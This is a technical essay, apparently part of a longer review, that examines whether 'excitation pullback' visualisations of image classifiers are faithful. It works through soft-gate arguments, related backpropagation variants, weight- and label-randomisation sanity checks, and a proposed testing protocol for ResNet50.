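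PVT complicates the claim that one method works on three architectures. Its temperatures for GELU and attention are both 1, which leaves the original gates and attention weights unchanged. With no softening, its direction differs from the gradient only because it omits the terms for how W(x) changes. ResNet50 and VGG11 have no such terms, so their directions differ from the gradient only because of softening. Good pictures from one kind of network are therefore not evidence for the change made to the other.

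The pictures also depend on how the network was trained. In 2025, Satkiewicz used an older set of ResNet50 weights and found it harder, though still possible, to get pictures of similar quality from the newer set. He suspected that the heavier regularisation in the newer training had changed the distribution of pre-activations. The later measurements also use the older weights, loaded with the same setting.

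### Does the soft gate equal an average gate?

The main argument for softening is that a soft gate averages a unit's hard gate over nearby images. Suppose the unit's pre-activation is z at the current image and varies nearby with a normal distribution of mean z and standard deviation σ. Its gate is then open on a fraction Φ(z/σ) of the nearby images. With σ = 0.6, the beak unit at −0.3 is open on 31% of them, which equals the value of its soft gate. Satkiewicz and colleagues want the average pullback over the neighbourhood, and they hope to get it from a single backward pass by using average gates.

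The signal reaching a pixel has passed through a gate in each of VGG11's ten ReLU layers. Soft gates multiply the averages of these gates, which gives the average of their product only if the gates vary independently. Suppose that each gate along some path is open on half of the nearby images. If the gates are independent, all ten are open together on about one image in a thousand. If they open and shut together, all ten are open on half of the images. Soft gates give the path a weight of about 1/1000 in both cases. Gates along a path are unlikely to be independent, because each layer computes its pre-activations from the output of the layer before.

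The argument fails even for two ReLUs in a row. ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function as ReLU(x), because the second ReLU changes nothing. If x varies around −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the average gradient of both is 0.31, and so is the soft pullback of the single ReLU. The soft pullback of the double ReLU is 0.15, the product of the inner gate, which is 0.31, and the outer gate, which is 0.5 because its input is 0.

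Another problem with using one τ for all ReLUs is that the soft pullback depends on how each unit is scaled. Writing the beak unit as 0.1 × ReLU(10x₂) gives the same score on every image, but changes its pre-activation on the example image from −0.3 to −3. The soft gate is then Φ(−5), or practically zero, and the beak disappears from the soft pullback. If the unit is written as 10 × ReLU(0.1x₂) instead, the gate is 0.48. The gradient is the same in every case. A soft pullback therefore reflects more than what the network computes, since two networks that agree on every possible image can have different soft pullbacks.

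Batch normalisation limits the problem by rescaling each unit's pre-activations to a common spread during training, but the network then learns a new scale for each unit. This may partly explain why the newer ResNet50 weights give worse pictures. The remedy is to set each unit's τ to σ, the spread of its pre-activation z near the image, because rescaling the unit doesn't change z/σ. The *Excitation Pullbacks* page lists per-neuron temperatures as future work, but they wouldn't fix the double ReLU.

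Satkiewicz and colleagues concede that independence is less plausible in networks with attention and LayerNorm, and offer the ascent as the remedy. The displacement after five steps is 20 times the sum of five directions of length 1, so up to scale it is the average of directions computed at five images. Only the first image is the original photograph, because the run made the other four by pushing towards the target class. By the third step of an ostrich run, the direction is computed on an image that already contains some ostrich features, and whatever appeared first gets reinforced. To average over the neighbourhood instead, one could compute soft pullbacks at nearby images chosen at random, regardless of the target class, and compare their average with the run's displacement.

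### Does the class score have to rise?

A small enough step along the gradient always raises the score unless the gradient is zero. A step along a soft pullback may not. Change the beak unit so that neck counts heavily against it, with the score

s = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−4x₁ + x₂ + b)

and choose an image and a bias b for which the pre-activations are again 2 and −0.3. The soft pullback is (1.00 − 4 × 0.31, 0.31), or about (−0.23, 0.31). A short step in this direction removes neck while the beak unit is still shut, so the score falls. After roughly a quarter of the full length of this vector, the beak unit opens and the score starts to climb. Adding the whole vector takes the score from 2 to about 2.71. Steps of length 20 may well jump over many such dips, but a jump can also land badly, and nothing in the backward rule prevents this.

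With a single hidden layer, the run climbs a smoothed version of the score, because the soft pullback is exactly the gradient of a network in which each ReLU is replaced by its average under normal noise. With two layers, the soft pullback need not be the gradient of any smooth function. For example, the score s = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + x₂) has soft pullback (Φ(x₁/τ) · g, g), where g is the soft gate of the outer ReLU. If this were the gradient of a smooth function, the derivative of the first component with respect to x₂ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to x₁, because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. At x₁ = −0.3, the inner ReLU outputs zero, so a small change in x₁ doesn't change g. A small change in x₂ does change g, and with it the first component, so the two derivatives differ and no such function exists.

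The published tables leave out the class score, so we can't tell from them whether PullbackAscent increases it. If an ostrich's neck became visible in the image but the ostrich score did not rise, that would be strong evidence that the visualisation is not faithful.

### From a kernel machine to an open hypothesis

The first version, from July 2025, made a more ambitious argument, which starts by splitting the class score into paths. A path runs from one pixel through one unit in each layer to the class, and it contributes the pixel's value times all the weights and gates on the way. A network with two pixels and two hidden layers of three units has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 paths to each class. With hard gates, one shut unit removes a path. With soft gates, a path through one nearly open unit with a gate of 0.31 keeps 31% of its weight, while a path through three such units keeps 3%. Softening therefore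 restores paths that a single weak unit interrupts but still suppresses paths that are weak throughout.

Satkiewicz conjectured that a core set of paths forms early in training. If so, the network's outputs should correlate strongly with those of a kernel machine, which is a linear model on a fixed transformation of the input. The soft pullback would then point roughly along the kernel machine's gradient, and Satkiewicz concluded that the soft pullback could be more faithful to the network's decision than the network's own gradient.

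He labelled the argument exploratory and called the contributions "preliminary and partly speculative". He also left open how close the agreement had to be, with thresholds anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Correlated outputs are not enough to support the final inference, because two models can score a set of photographs similarly and still rely on different parts of them. For example, a classifier that recognises horses by blue sky would agree with a proper horse detector on many photographs of horses outdoors.

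In the later version of the paper, Satkiewicz and colleagues move the kernel machine to an appendix, where they present the early fixing of strong paths as a hypothesis and leave investigating it to future work. In the main text, they replace the kernel machine with the argument about average gates. I think this more modest argument is better, because anyone can check its claim about a trained network on a single photograph. But even if the claim held perfectly, the soft pullback would be the average of the network's pullbacks near an image, and we still wouldn't know whether that average reveals the reasons for the answer *at* the image.

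One could also test the older hypothesis by saving copies of a network during training, imposing the open paths from an early copy on the final weights, and measuring how well the resulting scores agree with the final network's actual scores.

### Guided backpropagation and the recovered image

Researchers changed the backward pass long before this, and some of the most attractive results turned out to show very little about the network. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced the best-known case, guided backpropagation. At each ReLU, it passes the returning signal on only if the unit was active in the forward pass and the signal is positive. An older method, the deconvnet, requires only that the signal be positive.

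A more recent, related method gives the backward pass a fixed leak, so that inactive units let some signal through. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024) used it in networks whose activation has a small slope for negative numbers, and obtained much better aligned visualisations. Satkiewicz considers this a special case of his own rule and gives 0.3 as an example of the leak. The table shows what each rule passes back when a signal of +1 or −1 reaches an active or an inactive unit.

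| Rule | z = 2, signal +1 | z = 2, signal −1 | z = −0.3, signal +1 | z = −0.3, signal −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed leak of 0.3 | 1 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Soft pullback, τ = 0.6 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.31 | −0.31 |

The last two rows are nearly identical here and differ only for units that are firmly shut. At z = −3, the fixed leak still passes 0.3, while the soft gate passes practically nothing. The fixed leak is therefore a useful control. If five steps with the fixed leak produced equally clear necks, the exact shape of the gate would hardly matter, and the argument about average gates would not be needed to explain the pictures.

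In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why guided backpropagation produces such crisp images. They proved that on a simple convolutional network with many random filters, it approximately recovers the input image, independently of the network's decision. They attributed this to the removal of negative signals and the local connections of convolutional networks.

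A two-pixel version shows how the recovery works. Let the image be (1, 0), and let the network have 1,000 copies of the filter (1, 1) and 1,000 copies of (1, −1). All of them are active on this image. Give each copy an output weight of +1 or −1 at random, so that the class score means nothing. The gradient adds up the filters with random signs, and they mostly cancel, leaving about 45 in each pixel, in an arbitrary direction. Guided backpropagation throws away the copies with negative weights. About 500 of each kind survive, and their sum is

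500 × (1, 1) + 500 × (1, −1) = (1000, 0)

The result is a brighter copy of the image, because active filters resemble the image by definition and, with the negative signals removed, nothing cancels that resemblance. In a convolutional network each filter covers a small patch, so this happens patch by patch and the fine detail survives. This also helps explain why guided backpropagation does badly when researchers randomise a network's weights.

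Soft pullbacks keep the local connections but don't remove negative signals. In the example, every copy of a filter has the same soft gate, so the random signs still cancel and the backward pass doesn't recover the image. The proof by Nie and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to soft pullbacks.

Softening the gates would itself introduce a subtler trace of the photograph, by making the noise stronger where the photograph has strong edges. On a perfectly flat patch, filters that respond only to contrast have pre-activations of zero, so all their soft gates are 0.5. On a patch with very strong contrast, about half of the gates are near 1 and half near 0. With random output weights, the strength of the noise depends on the average squared gate, which is 0.25 on the flat patch and about 0.5 on the high-contrast patch, so the noise is about √2, or 1.4, times as strong on the latter. Hard gates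 give the same noise strength for faint and strong contrast. This calculation covers a single layer of random filters, and deeper networks could strengthen or remove the effect.

### Rules that lose the class on the way back

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf examined a wider family of modified rules in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) and found a different defect. Most of the rules produced maps that hardly depended on the weights of the later layers, which contribute most to telling classes apart. The exception was DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference input.

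Their theoretical explanation covers rules that pass back only positive contributions. Under these rules, every backward step multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches rank one. A rank-one matrix maps every input to a multiple of the same vector, so every class produces the same picture at the pixels, differing only in strength.

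The signals for different classes quickly become similar as they pass backward. For example, if the signals are (1, 0) for "ostrich" and (0, 1) for "church", a backward step that turns (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b) changes them to (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their similarity, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, rises from 0 to 0.8 in that one step. A cosine of 0 means the signals are at right angles, and 1 means they point the same way.

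| Backward steps | Ostrich signal | Church signal | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Excitation Backprop is one of the rules that behave this way. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with the excitation pullbacks of 2025.

Soft pullbacks have non-negative gates and max-pooling shares, but they keep the trained weights of the linear and convolutional layers, including their signs. The matrices in the product therefore have negative entries, so the theorem's main condition fails. Softening also removes one way of losing information, because a soft gate only shrinks the signal of a shut unit, which a hard gate would delete.

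Negative entries don't guarantee that the classes stay apart, though. Repeatedly turning (a, b) into (a − b, a + b) rotates and stretches both signals but keeps them at right angles. But if each step turns (a, b) into (2a − b, −a + 2b), the signals become nearly the same pattern with opposite signs, and their cosine is −0.976 after two steps. A real network could behave either way, depending on its trained weights.

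Sixt and colleagues also provide a measurement that would answer the question. They send two different signals back from a late layer and record the cosine between them at every layer on the way. Applying this to soft pullbacks would also show in which layers any convergence happens. Satkiewicz and colleagues report correlations between maps for different classes that are far from 1 or −1 on most photographs, which rules out complete convergence.

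### Averaging over real neighbours instead

If the aim is an average over nearby images, the direct approach is to compute one. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds random noise to an image many times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇s(x + noise)

On the original two-unit network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 opens the beak gate in 31% of the noisy copies, so with enough copies SmoothGrad gives (1.00, 0.31), the same as the soft pullback. The two methods differ on deeper networks because SmoothGrad runs every noisy copy through the real network. It therefore accounts for gates that open and shut together, and doesn't need to assume that gates are independent. It gives 0.31 for both the single and the double ReLU, and rewriting a unit at another scale doesn't change its result.

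With unlimited copies, SmoothGrad is also the gradient of the average score over noisy versions of the image, so small steps along it raise that average. But noisy photographs are unlike anything in an ordinary network's training set, so the network's gates on them may be a poor guide to its gates on natural images similar to the photograph. Soft gates are computed from the photograph alone, but they are only a rough estimate of how the gates would behave on similar images.

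Soft pullbacks are also faster to compute than SmoothGrad. For ten images on ResNet50, a soft pullback took 0.097 seconds and SmoothGrad took 2.6 seconds on the same computer. The full five-step PullbackAscent was about six times as fast as a single SmoothGrad map.

The soft pullback evidently does more than approximate SmoothGrad with less computation. The published differences imply that SmoothGrad's Infidelity on ResNet50 is more than nine times that of a single soft pullback, which would be strange if both approximated the same direction well. Some of the gap may be noise from averaging too few noisy copies of the image, and some may come from the difference between pixel noise and real variation among photographs. The rest would have to come from softening itself.

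DAVE, a method for vision transformers by Wróbel and colleagues (2026), also averages over perturbed inputs. It splits the transformer's input gradient into parts and keeps those that remain stable when the image changes slightly. This makes it a useful comparison for the PVT runs, where the pullback method drops part of the gradient without averaging over nearby images. A feature that appears in both methods' pictures is unlikely to result only from dropping those terms.

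For the convolutional networks, the most informative comparison would be to run a third ascent alongside PullbackAscent and GradientAscent. It would start from the same photographs and take the same five steps of length 20, but follow SmoothGrad, averaged over enough noisy copies that adding more no longer changes the direction. If necks and beaks appeared, averaging over real gates would be enough to reveal them, and soft gates would be a fast approximation that could reasonably be said to describe the network. If only speckle appeared, the average-gate argument could not explain why the pullback pictures are readable, and there would be much more reason to suspect that softening imposes its own smoothness.

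## Testing with randomised weights

If softened gates themselves make a picture smooth, they should also do so in an untrained network. The weight randomisation test checks for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and repeating the visualisation on the same photograph. Any features that remain can't have come from training.

### The original procedure

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the test for attribution maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In cascading randomisation, they randomise the weights of the layer that computes the class scores, then those of each layer below it in turn, down to the layer that receives the pixels. After each step, they recompute the map and compare it with the original. In layer-by-layer randomisation, they randomise one layer at a time while the others keep their trained weights, which shows whether a map depends more on the early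 layers or the late ones.

They randomised their ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, in 17 stages, resetting the biases and batch normalisation variables along with the filter weights. They also trained two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

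They used four measures of similarity between maps.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Rank correlation of absolute values | The order of the pixels by the size of their weights, whatever the sign |
| Signed rank correlation | The order of the pixels from the most negative weight to the most positive |
| SSIM (structural similarity) | Brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows |
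| HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) | The directions of edges within cells of 16 × 16 pixels |

Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise to find out what counts as a low value. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a similarity of 0.2 is clearly more than noise would give. But two maps of the same photograph can share its edges even if they have nothing else in common, and this comparison doesn't show whether 0.2 is high for such a pair.

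### Which maps changed

Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed the same on every network and dataset, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. This agrees with the proof by Nie and colleagues that the method approximately recovers the input image. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a GradCAM map, also failed. GradCAM weights and adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer to show roughly where the evidence for a class lies.

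Their medical example used an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a patient's age from an X-ray of the skeleton. Its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map of the same architecture with random weights. A doctor using the map to check which bones the network relied on would have seen almost the same picture from an untrained network.

The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, so Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. But GradCAM's result depends on the measure. On Inception v3, its SSIM values stayed among the highest, along with those of the two failing methods.

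The results for Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients depended on the similarity measure. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image, usually black, to the input, and multiplies this average by the difference between the two images. With both methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of Inception v3. The rank correlation of absolute values, SSIM and HOG all reflected this resemblance, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* also points out that some measures distinguished the trained network from the random one even though the maps looked much the same to the eye.

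### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and needs neither a network nor training data. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on three photographs and compared the results with attribution maps from Inception v3. Some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, looked strikingly like the detected edges. The edges sometimes fell on the parts of the object that a person would expect to matter for the class. When Adebayo and colleagues blanked out everything in a photograph except its edges, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM still produced maps that looked similar to the originals.

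They explain part of this with a network that has one convolutional filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum at the end. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, the ReLUs are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant, while around an edge the pattern of active ReLUs is different.

A single row of pixels is enough to show the effect. The left half is dark (0) and the right half is bright (1). Each unit takes the value of the pixel on its right, subtracts twice the value of the pixel on its left, and passes the result through a ReLU. The score is the sum of the units' outputs.

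| | Dark, far from the edge | Two dark pixels at the edge | Two bright pixels at the edge | Bright, far from the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft pullback, τ = 0.6 | −0.50 | −1.40 | 0.86 | −0.05 |

The filter is arbitrary and untrained, but the edge shows up perfectly in the gradient. Softening the gates weakens the contrast a little, but the edge is still easy to see. A random network can therefore leave traces of the photograph in a soft pullback, even though soft pullbacks, unlike guided backpropagation, don't discard negative signals. The strength of those traces after fifty layers has to be measured.

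### What a pass or a failure permits

A map that fails the test can't help anyone debug a network, because it wouldn't change if the network had learned something different. Adebayo and colleagues describe this in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or data that don't affect the map. An invariance makes a method unsuitable only for tasks where those changes matter. A map that doesn't depend on the weights could still reveal something about the architecture, as the *Deep Image Prior* experiments did for image-generating networks.

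*Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls the test a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should satisfy. The test isn't sufficient, because passing it rules out only one of many ways a picture can be unfaithful. A program that printed fresh random noise for every network would pass with a correlation of zero. A picture of the first layer's filters would also pass because it depends on training, even though it is the same for "ostrich" and "church".

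A failure is also hard to interpret, because the result may depend on how the experimenter compares the maps. Much of the later dispute is about this.

### Signs, activations and noise

In 2018, Sundararajan and Taly replied to an earlier paper by Adebayo's group, arguing that Integrated Gradients had only appeared insensitive to the weights because the analysis ignored the signs of the map's values and included pixels whose attribution is always zero. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, whatever the network.

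Their point can be checked by calculation. In this example, a white digit covers a fifth of a black image, and two independent sets of random normal numbers stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks. Multiplying the image by each set gives two products with an expected correlation of zero. Taking absolute values raises the correlation to 0.58, and also leaving out the black background brings it back to zero. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random vectors and found that the structure of the input dominates the product.

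The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. The 2018 sanity-check paper reports both signed and unsigned correlations, and the signed ones collapse when the weights are randomised. But a person looking at a map mainly notices its outline, which survives. That is a defect in a method meant to show people something, even if the underlying values have changed.

The signed measure has its own weakness. For a fixed image, backpropagation makes both the gradient and the soft pullback linear in the final layer's weights, so reversing the sign of those weights reverses the sign of the whole map. If the weights are drawn at random from a distribution symmetric around zero, both signs are equally likely. The expected correlation with the original map is therefore exactly zero, even if every random network produces the same outline in positive or negative. We learn very little about these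 methods from an average signed correlation of zero. The typical size of the correlation, ignoring its sign, is more informative.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder et al., 2023) raises two further objections. One is that randomising from the top down leaves much of the forward pass intact. While the lower layers keep their trained weights, their activations stay the same, and channels with large activations are likely to keep contributing strongly to the output. If two channels have activations of 10 and 1, and each is given a random output weight from the same normal distribution, the first makes the larger contribution about 94% of the time. A map that highlights the first channel before and after randomisation is then correct both times, but a test that requires a complete change would penalise it.

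Their other objection is that the test favours noisy maps. If neighbouring pixels in a map are only weakly related, the map will hardly resemble any other map, so it scores well on the test regardless of what it shows. GradientAscent would benefit from this. On ResNet50, the largest change in its displacement under slight alterations to the photograph averages 1.27 times the displacement's length, compared with 0.24 for PullbackAscent. For displacements of equal length, these figures correspond to cosines of about 0.20 and 0.97 between the original and changed displacements. The GradientAscent picture changes almost completely even when the weights are fixed, so a further change after randomisation would not be evidence that the picture depends on training. PullbackAscent is stable enough for the test to be informative.

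Hedström and colleagues (2024), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two fixes for the test. The smoothed version averages each map over several noisy copies of the input before comparing it, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The efficient version measures the complexity of the map for the trained network and for the fully randomised one, instead of comparing the maps directly. A rise in complexity after randomisation counts in the method's favour. This version randomises all the layers at once, so their order doesn't matter.

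Entropy can serve as the measure of complexity:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of pixels whose weights fall in the i-th range of values. A map with 90% of its pixels in one range and 10% in another has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while one spread evenly over eight ranges has 3 bits. This removes the need for a similarity measure but introduces a different bias. A map that is already noisy on the trained network has little room to become more complex, so a faithful but noisy gradient would score badly. Entropy also ignores where the pixels are, and a picture of an ostrich has exactly the same entropy as the same pixels shuffled. For class visualisations that is a serious drawback, because the arrangement of the pixels is what makes them recognisable.

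The original cascade is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied it to a new transformer in 2025 and reported the absolute values of the rank and Pearson correlations, so a map with all its signs reversed would count as unchanged. The rank correlation fell more steeply than the Pearson correlation at the final classification layer.

### Adapting the test to an ascent run

Adebayo and colleagues designed their test for attribution maps. The test needs a few changes to work with gradient ascent, which takes several normalised steps. The adaptation proposed here is based on reasoning about how the method works and has no published validation.

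Normalised steps make the size of the change uninformative. Each PullbackAscent step has length 20 even if the pullback is tiny, so a random network will alter a photograph about as much as a trained one. Stretching the difference images for display then gives both full contrast. The comparison should use the direction of the displacement, measured by the cosine, and whether people can recognise the target in it.

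The random network also has to be a fair substitute, and batch normalisation is the main obstacle. In ResNet50 and VGG11, each channel passes through

z = γ · (a − m)/s + β

before its ReLU or before joining a shortcut connection. Here a is the output of the convolution, m and s are a mean and a standard deviation stored during training, and γ and β are learned. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks*, one of the versions of the pullback paper, credits these layers with making a single τ workable for the whole network.

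With random filters, the stored m and s no longer match the filters' outputs. Suppose a channel had a standard deviation of 2 in training and the random filter produces 0.2. With γ = 1, the pre-activations then have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. At τ = 0.6, typical gates lie between 0.43 and 0.57, so the layer is almost linear and PullbackAscent tends to draw the same texture on every photograph. If the random filter produces 20 instead, nearly every gate is close to 0 or 1, and the run turns into GradientAscent. In both cases the picture would change because the gates' effective temperature had changed, and the experimenter might wrongly attribute this to the loss of learned features.

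The published sweeps suggest that this matters in practice. Halving τ from 0.6 to 0.3 has the same effect on the soft gates as doubling every pre-activation. On ResNet50, halving τ raised the Infidelity of a single soft pullback from 6.0 to 25.5.

The remedy is to pass a few thousand photographs through the randomised network and store new values of m and s. In a top-down cascade, only the randomised layers need new values, since everything below them is unchanged. When a single early layer is random, all the trained layers above it also need new values because they receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. Shortcut connections and the learned γ can still give the random network a different spread of pre-activations from the trained one. A second set of runs should therefore multiply each ReLU's τ by the ratio of its new pre-activation spread to its old one. PVT doesn't need recalibration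 because LayerNorm computes its statistics from each image.

### A floor and a ceiling for similarity

The cosine between two random directions in 150,528 dimensions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. A cosine above 0.0026 is not necessarily a sign of failure, because smooth images have fewer independent values and so tend to have larger cosines by chance. If colours change only between blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, an image has 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 independent values, and the typical size of the cosine between two random images rises to 0.041.

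The starting photograph can raise this cosine much further. In the earlier example of clipping, a run that added only random noise still darkened a pure white sky. If the sky fills half of the photograph and the rest is mid-grey, the clipped displacements of two unrelated runs of this kind have a cosine of 1/6 (about 0.17), even though no network is involved. The protocol should therefore compare displacements before clipping.

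The experimenter can get a more realistic baseline for similarity by comparing the trained network's displacement on one photograph with the random network's displacement on another. Any similarity comes from smoothness and from what photographs in general have in common. If the similarity is higher when both networks start from the same photograph, the increase comes from that photograph.

The test also needs a ceiling, which is the similarity between visualisations from two networks trained from different random starts. Both networks may have learned what an ostrich looks like, yet their visualisations may show its neck in slightly different places. A pattern of alternating light and dark stripes, each 8 pixels wide, has a cosine of −1 with the same pattern moved by 8 pixels, although a person would call them the same texture. If the visualisations from two trained networks have a cosine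 of only 0.05, a value of 0.04 for a random network is not low.

Let r be the root mean square cosine between trained and random networks on the same photographs, f the floor and c the ceiling, both computed in the same way. The share of the attainable similarity that survives randomisation is

(r − f) / (c − f)

With f = 0.04, c = 0.30 and r = 0.06, the share, (r − f)/(c − f), is 8%. With r = 0.25 instead, it is 81%. When c is barely above f, the denominator is close to zero and the cosine is inconclusive. This will probably happen with GradientAscent.

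### A protocol for ResNet50

1. Draw 200 ImageNet validation photographs at random, and for each one a target class that it doesn't contain. Fix the settings in advance: five steps of length 20, τ = 0.6 for ReLU and 0.3 for max-pooling.
2. Randomise the final layer, then the four groups of convolutional blocks from last to first, and then the opening layers. This makes six stages. Repeat the cascade with five sets of random weights, recalibrating every copy, and check that the fully random ones classify at chance, about 0.1%.
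3. Train two more ResNet50 networks from different random starts, using the same recipe as the network under test.
4. Run PullbackAscent and GradientAscent on all 33 networks. Repeat the runs on the fully random networks from a plain grey image, so that nothing in the result can come from a photograph.
5. Compute r, f and c from the displacements before clipping. Also compute the rank correlation between the absolute displacement and the output of an edge detector on the original photograph.
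6. Mix the difference images from trained and random networks, display them all by the same rule, and ask people who don't know the source to choose the target from ten class names. Chance is 10%.

The five sets of random weights matter more for the uncertainty than the 200 photographs do. All the photographs tested with one set of weights go through the same random network, so an unusual set affects the results for all of them. The report should give the range of r across the five sets.

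Pictures from the early stages of the cascade should be interpreted differently from those made with fully random weights. After the first stage, the network has lost only the connection between its learned features and the class names. Eyes, fur and wheels may well still appear, as expected, but they should no longer match the target. If an ostrich's neck keeps appearing when the "ostrich" output is a random mixture of features, the neck isn't specific to ostriches. By the last stage, no learned features remain, so anything recognisable must come from the photograph, the architecture, the backward rule or the viewer.

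| Outcome | Reading |
|---|---|
| The surviving share is near zero, and people identify the target only in pictures from trained networks | Pass: training supplied the recognisable features, though the network may not rely on them |
| The surviving share is high, and random networks reproduce outlines of the photograph but no target | The photograph supplies part of the picture, so its outlines are not evidence about the class |
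| People identify the target in pictures from fully random networks more often than chance | Fail: something other than training supplies features that people accept as the class |
| Random networks draw the same smooth texture from photographs and from grey | The architecture and the backward rule have a texture of their own, which also needs discounting in the trained pictures |
| The ceiling is no higher than the floor | The cosine is uninformative, and the verdict rests on what people recognise |
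| The picture changes with a fixed τ but survives when τ follows the spread of the pre-activations | The fixed-τ result reflects gate temperature, and the run with adjusted τ is the one to judge |

More than one row can apply to the same picture. For example, a neck might appear only with trained weights while the outline appears with any weights, and each should then get its own verdict. The thresholds for "near zero" and "high" are a matter of judgement, so the experimenter should set them before looking at the pictures.

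### No published weight test for pullbacks

The latest version of the pullback paper doesn't include a weight randomisation test. Satkiewicz and colleagues call one of their six measures, Random Logit, a sanity check, and Quantus, the library they use to evaluate explanations, groups it under randomisation. But Random Logit compares the maps for two classes on the same trained network. FusionPullback, which they also test, adds noise to the weights and averages the maps of the slightly altered networks, but those networks keep what they have learned. The experiments in the *ReLU Networks* version use pretrained ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121, with the ordinary gradient as the only control.

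The comparison with GradientAscent can't fill this gap, because it keeps the trained weights.

Soft pullbacks probably won't fail in the way guided backpropagation did. They keep the signs of the weights, and randomising the final layer automatically makes their average signed correlation with the original zero, so a low signed correlation would be almost no evidence for the method. The images produced from the random networks would be more informative. If five steps on a fully random ResNet50 gave only faint outlines and formless texture, the backward rule alone would no longer plausibly explain the ostrich's neck. The main visual evidence for the method would be very weak, however, if those steps gave curves that people readily took for necks.

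Computing time is no obstacle. At the published speed of 0.42 seconds for ten images, the 6,600 PullbackAscent runs from photographs would take under five minutes on a consumer graphics card, and GradientAscent would add about three minutes. Training the two extra networks for the ceiling would take far longer, but the fully random pictures don't depend on them, so anyone with the existing code could make those pictures first.

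## Testing with randomised labels and other target classes

A network with random weights differs from a trained one in almost every way, so a picture can change in the weight test for reasons unrelated to the class. The label randomisation test changes less: the experimenter shuffles the labels of the training photographs, trains a second network with the shuffled labels, and compares its pictures with those of a network trained on the true labels. Another test, which takes less compute, keeps the trained network and changes only the target class.

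### What shuffling removes

If the labels are shuffled at random in a training set with ten classes of 1,000 photographs each, about 100 photographs of churches keep the label "church". The other 900 or so photographs with that label show the other nine classes, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, with about 100 from each. Nothing in a photograph now predicts its label. A large network can still memorise the labels of nearly all the training photographs, but it does no better than guessing on new ones.

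A network trained on randomised labels has fitted the same photographs as its counterpart trained on the true labels, and lacks only the link between what a photograph contains and the name of its class. If gradient ascent towards "church" produces steeples on both networks, the steeples can't come from that link. Adebayo and colleagues, who proposed the test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give a medical example. If an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it doesn't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

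A network trained on shuffled labels still learns from the images, though. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) show mathematically that training on random labels aligns a network's weights with the main directions in which the images vary. They also found that networks first trained on random labels learned later tasks faster than networks trained from scratch, even after accounting for simple effects such as the scale of the weights. The shuffled network may therefore have learned any edges or textures in its pictures from the photographs. Comparing its pictures with those from a third network, with random weights, helps to test this.

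| Networks whose pictures contain the feature | Likely source |
|---|---|
| True labels only | The link between content and class |
| True and shuffled labels, but not random weights | What training on these photographs teaches under any labels, including memorised details |
| All three | The starting photograph, the architecture, the backward rule or the viewer |

### Results on digits and clothing

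Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test with their two small networks on MNIST digits and Fashion MNIST clothing, but not on ImageNet. They trained each network with shuffled labels until it fitted more than 95% of those labels, and confirmed that its accuracy on test images was at chance. They computed maps for the same test images on the networks trained with true and shuffled labels, and compared the maps by eye and by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the map values.

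| Method | What happened to the map under shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Gradient and SmoothGrad | Changed substantially |
| GradCAM | Changed, and broke into more disconnected patches |
| Guided backpropagation | Changed visibly, but still gave positive weight to most of the digit |
| Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients | Many signs changed, but the shape of the digit or garment remained |

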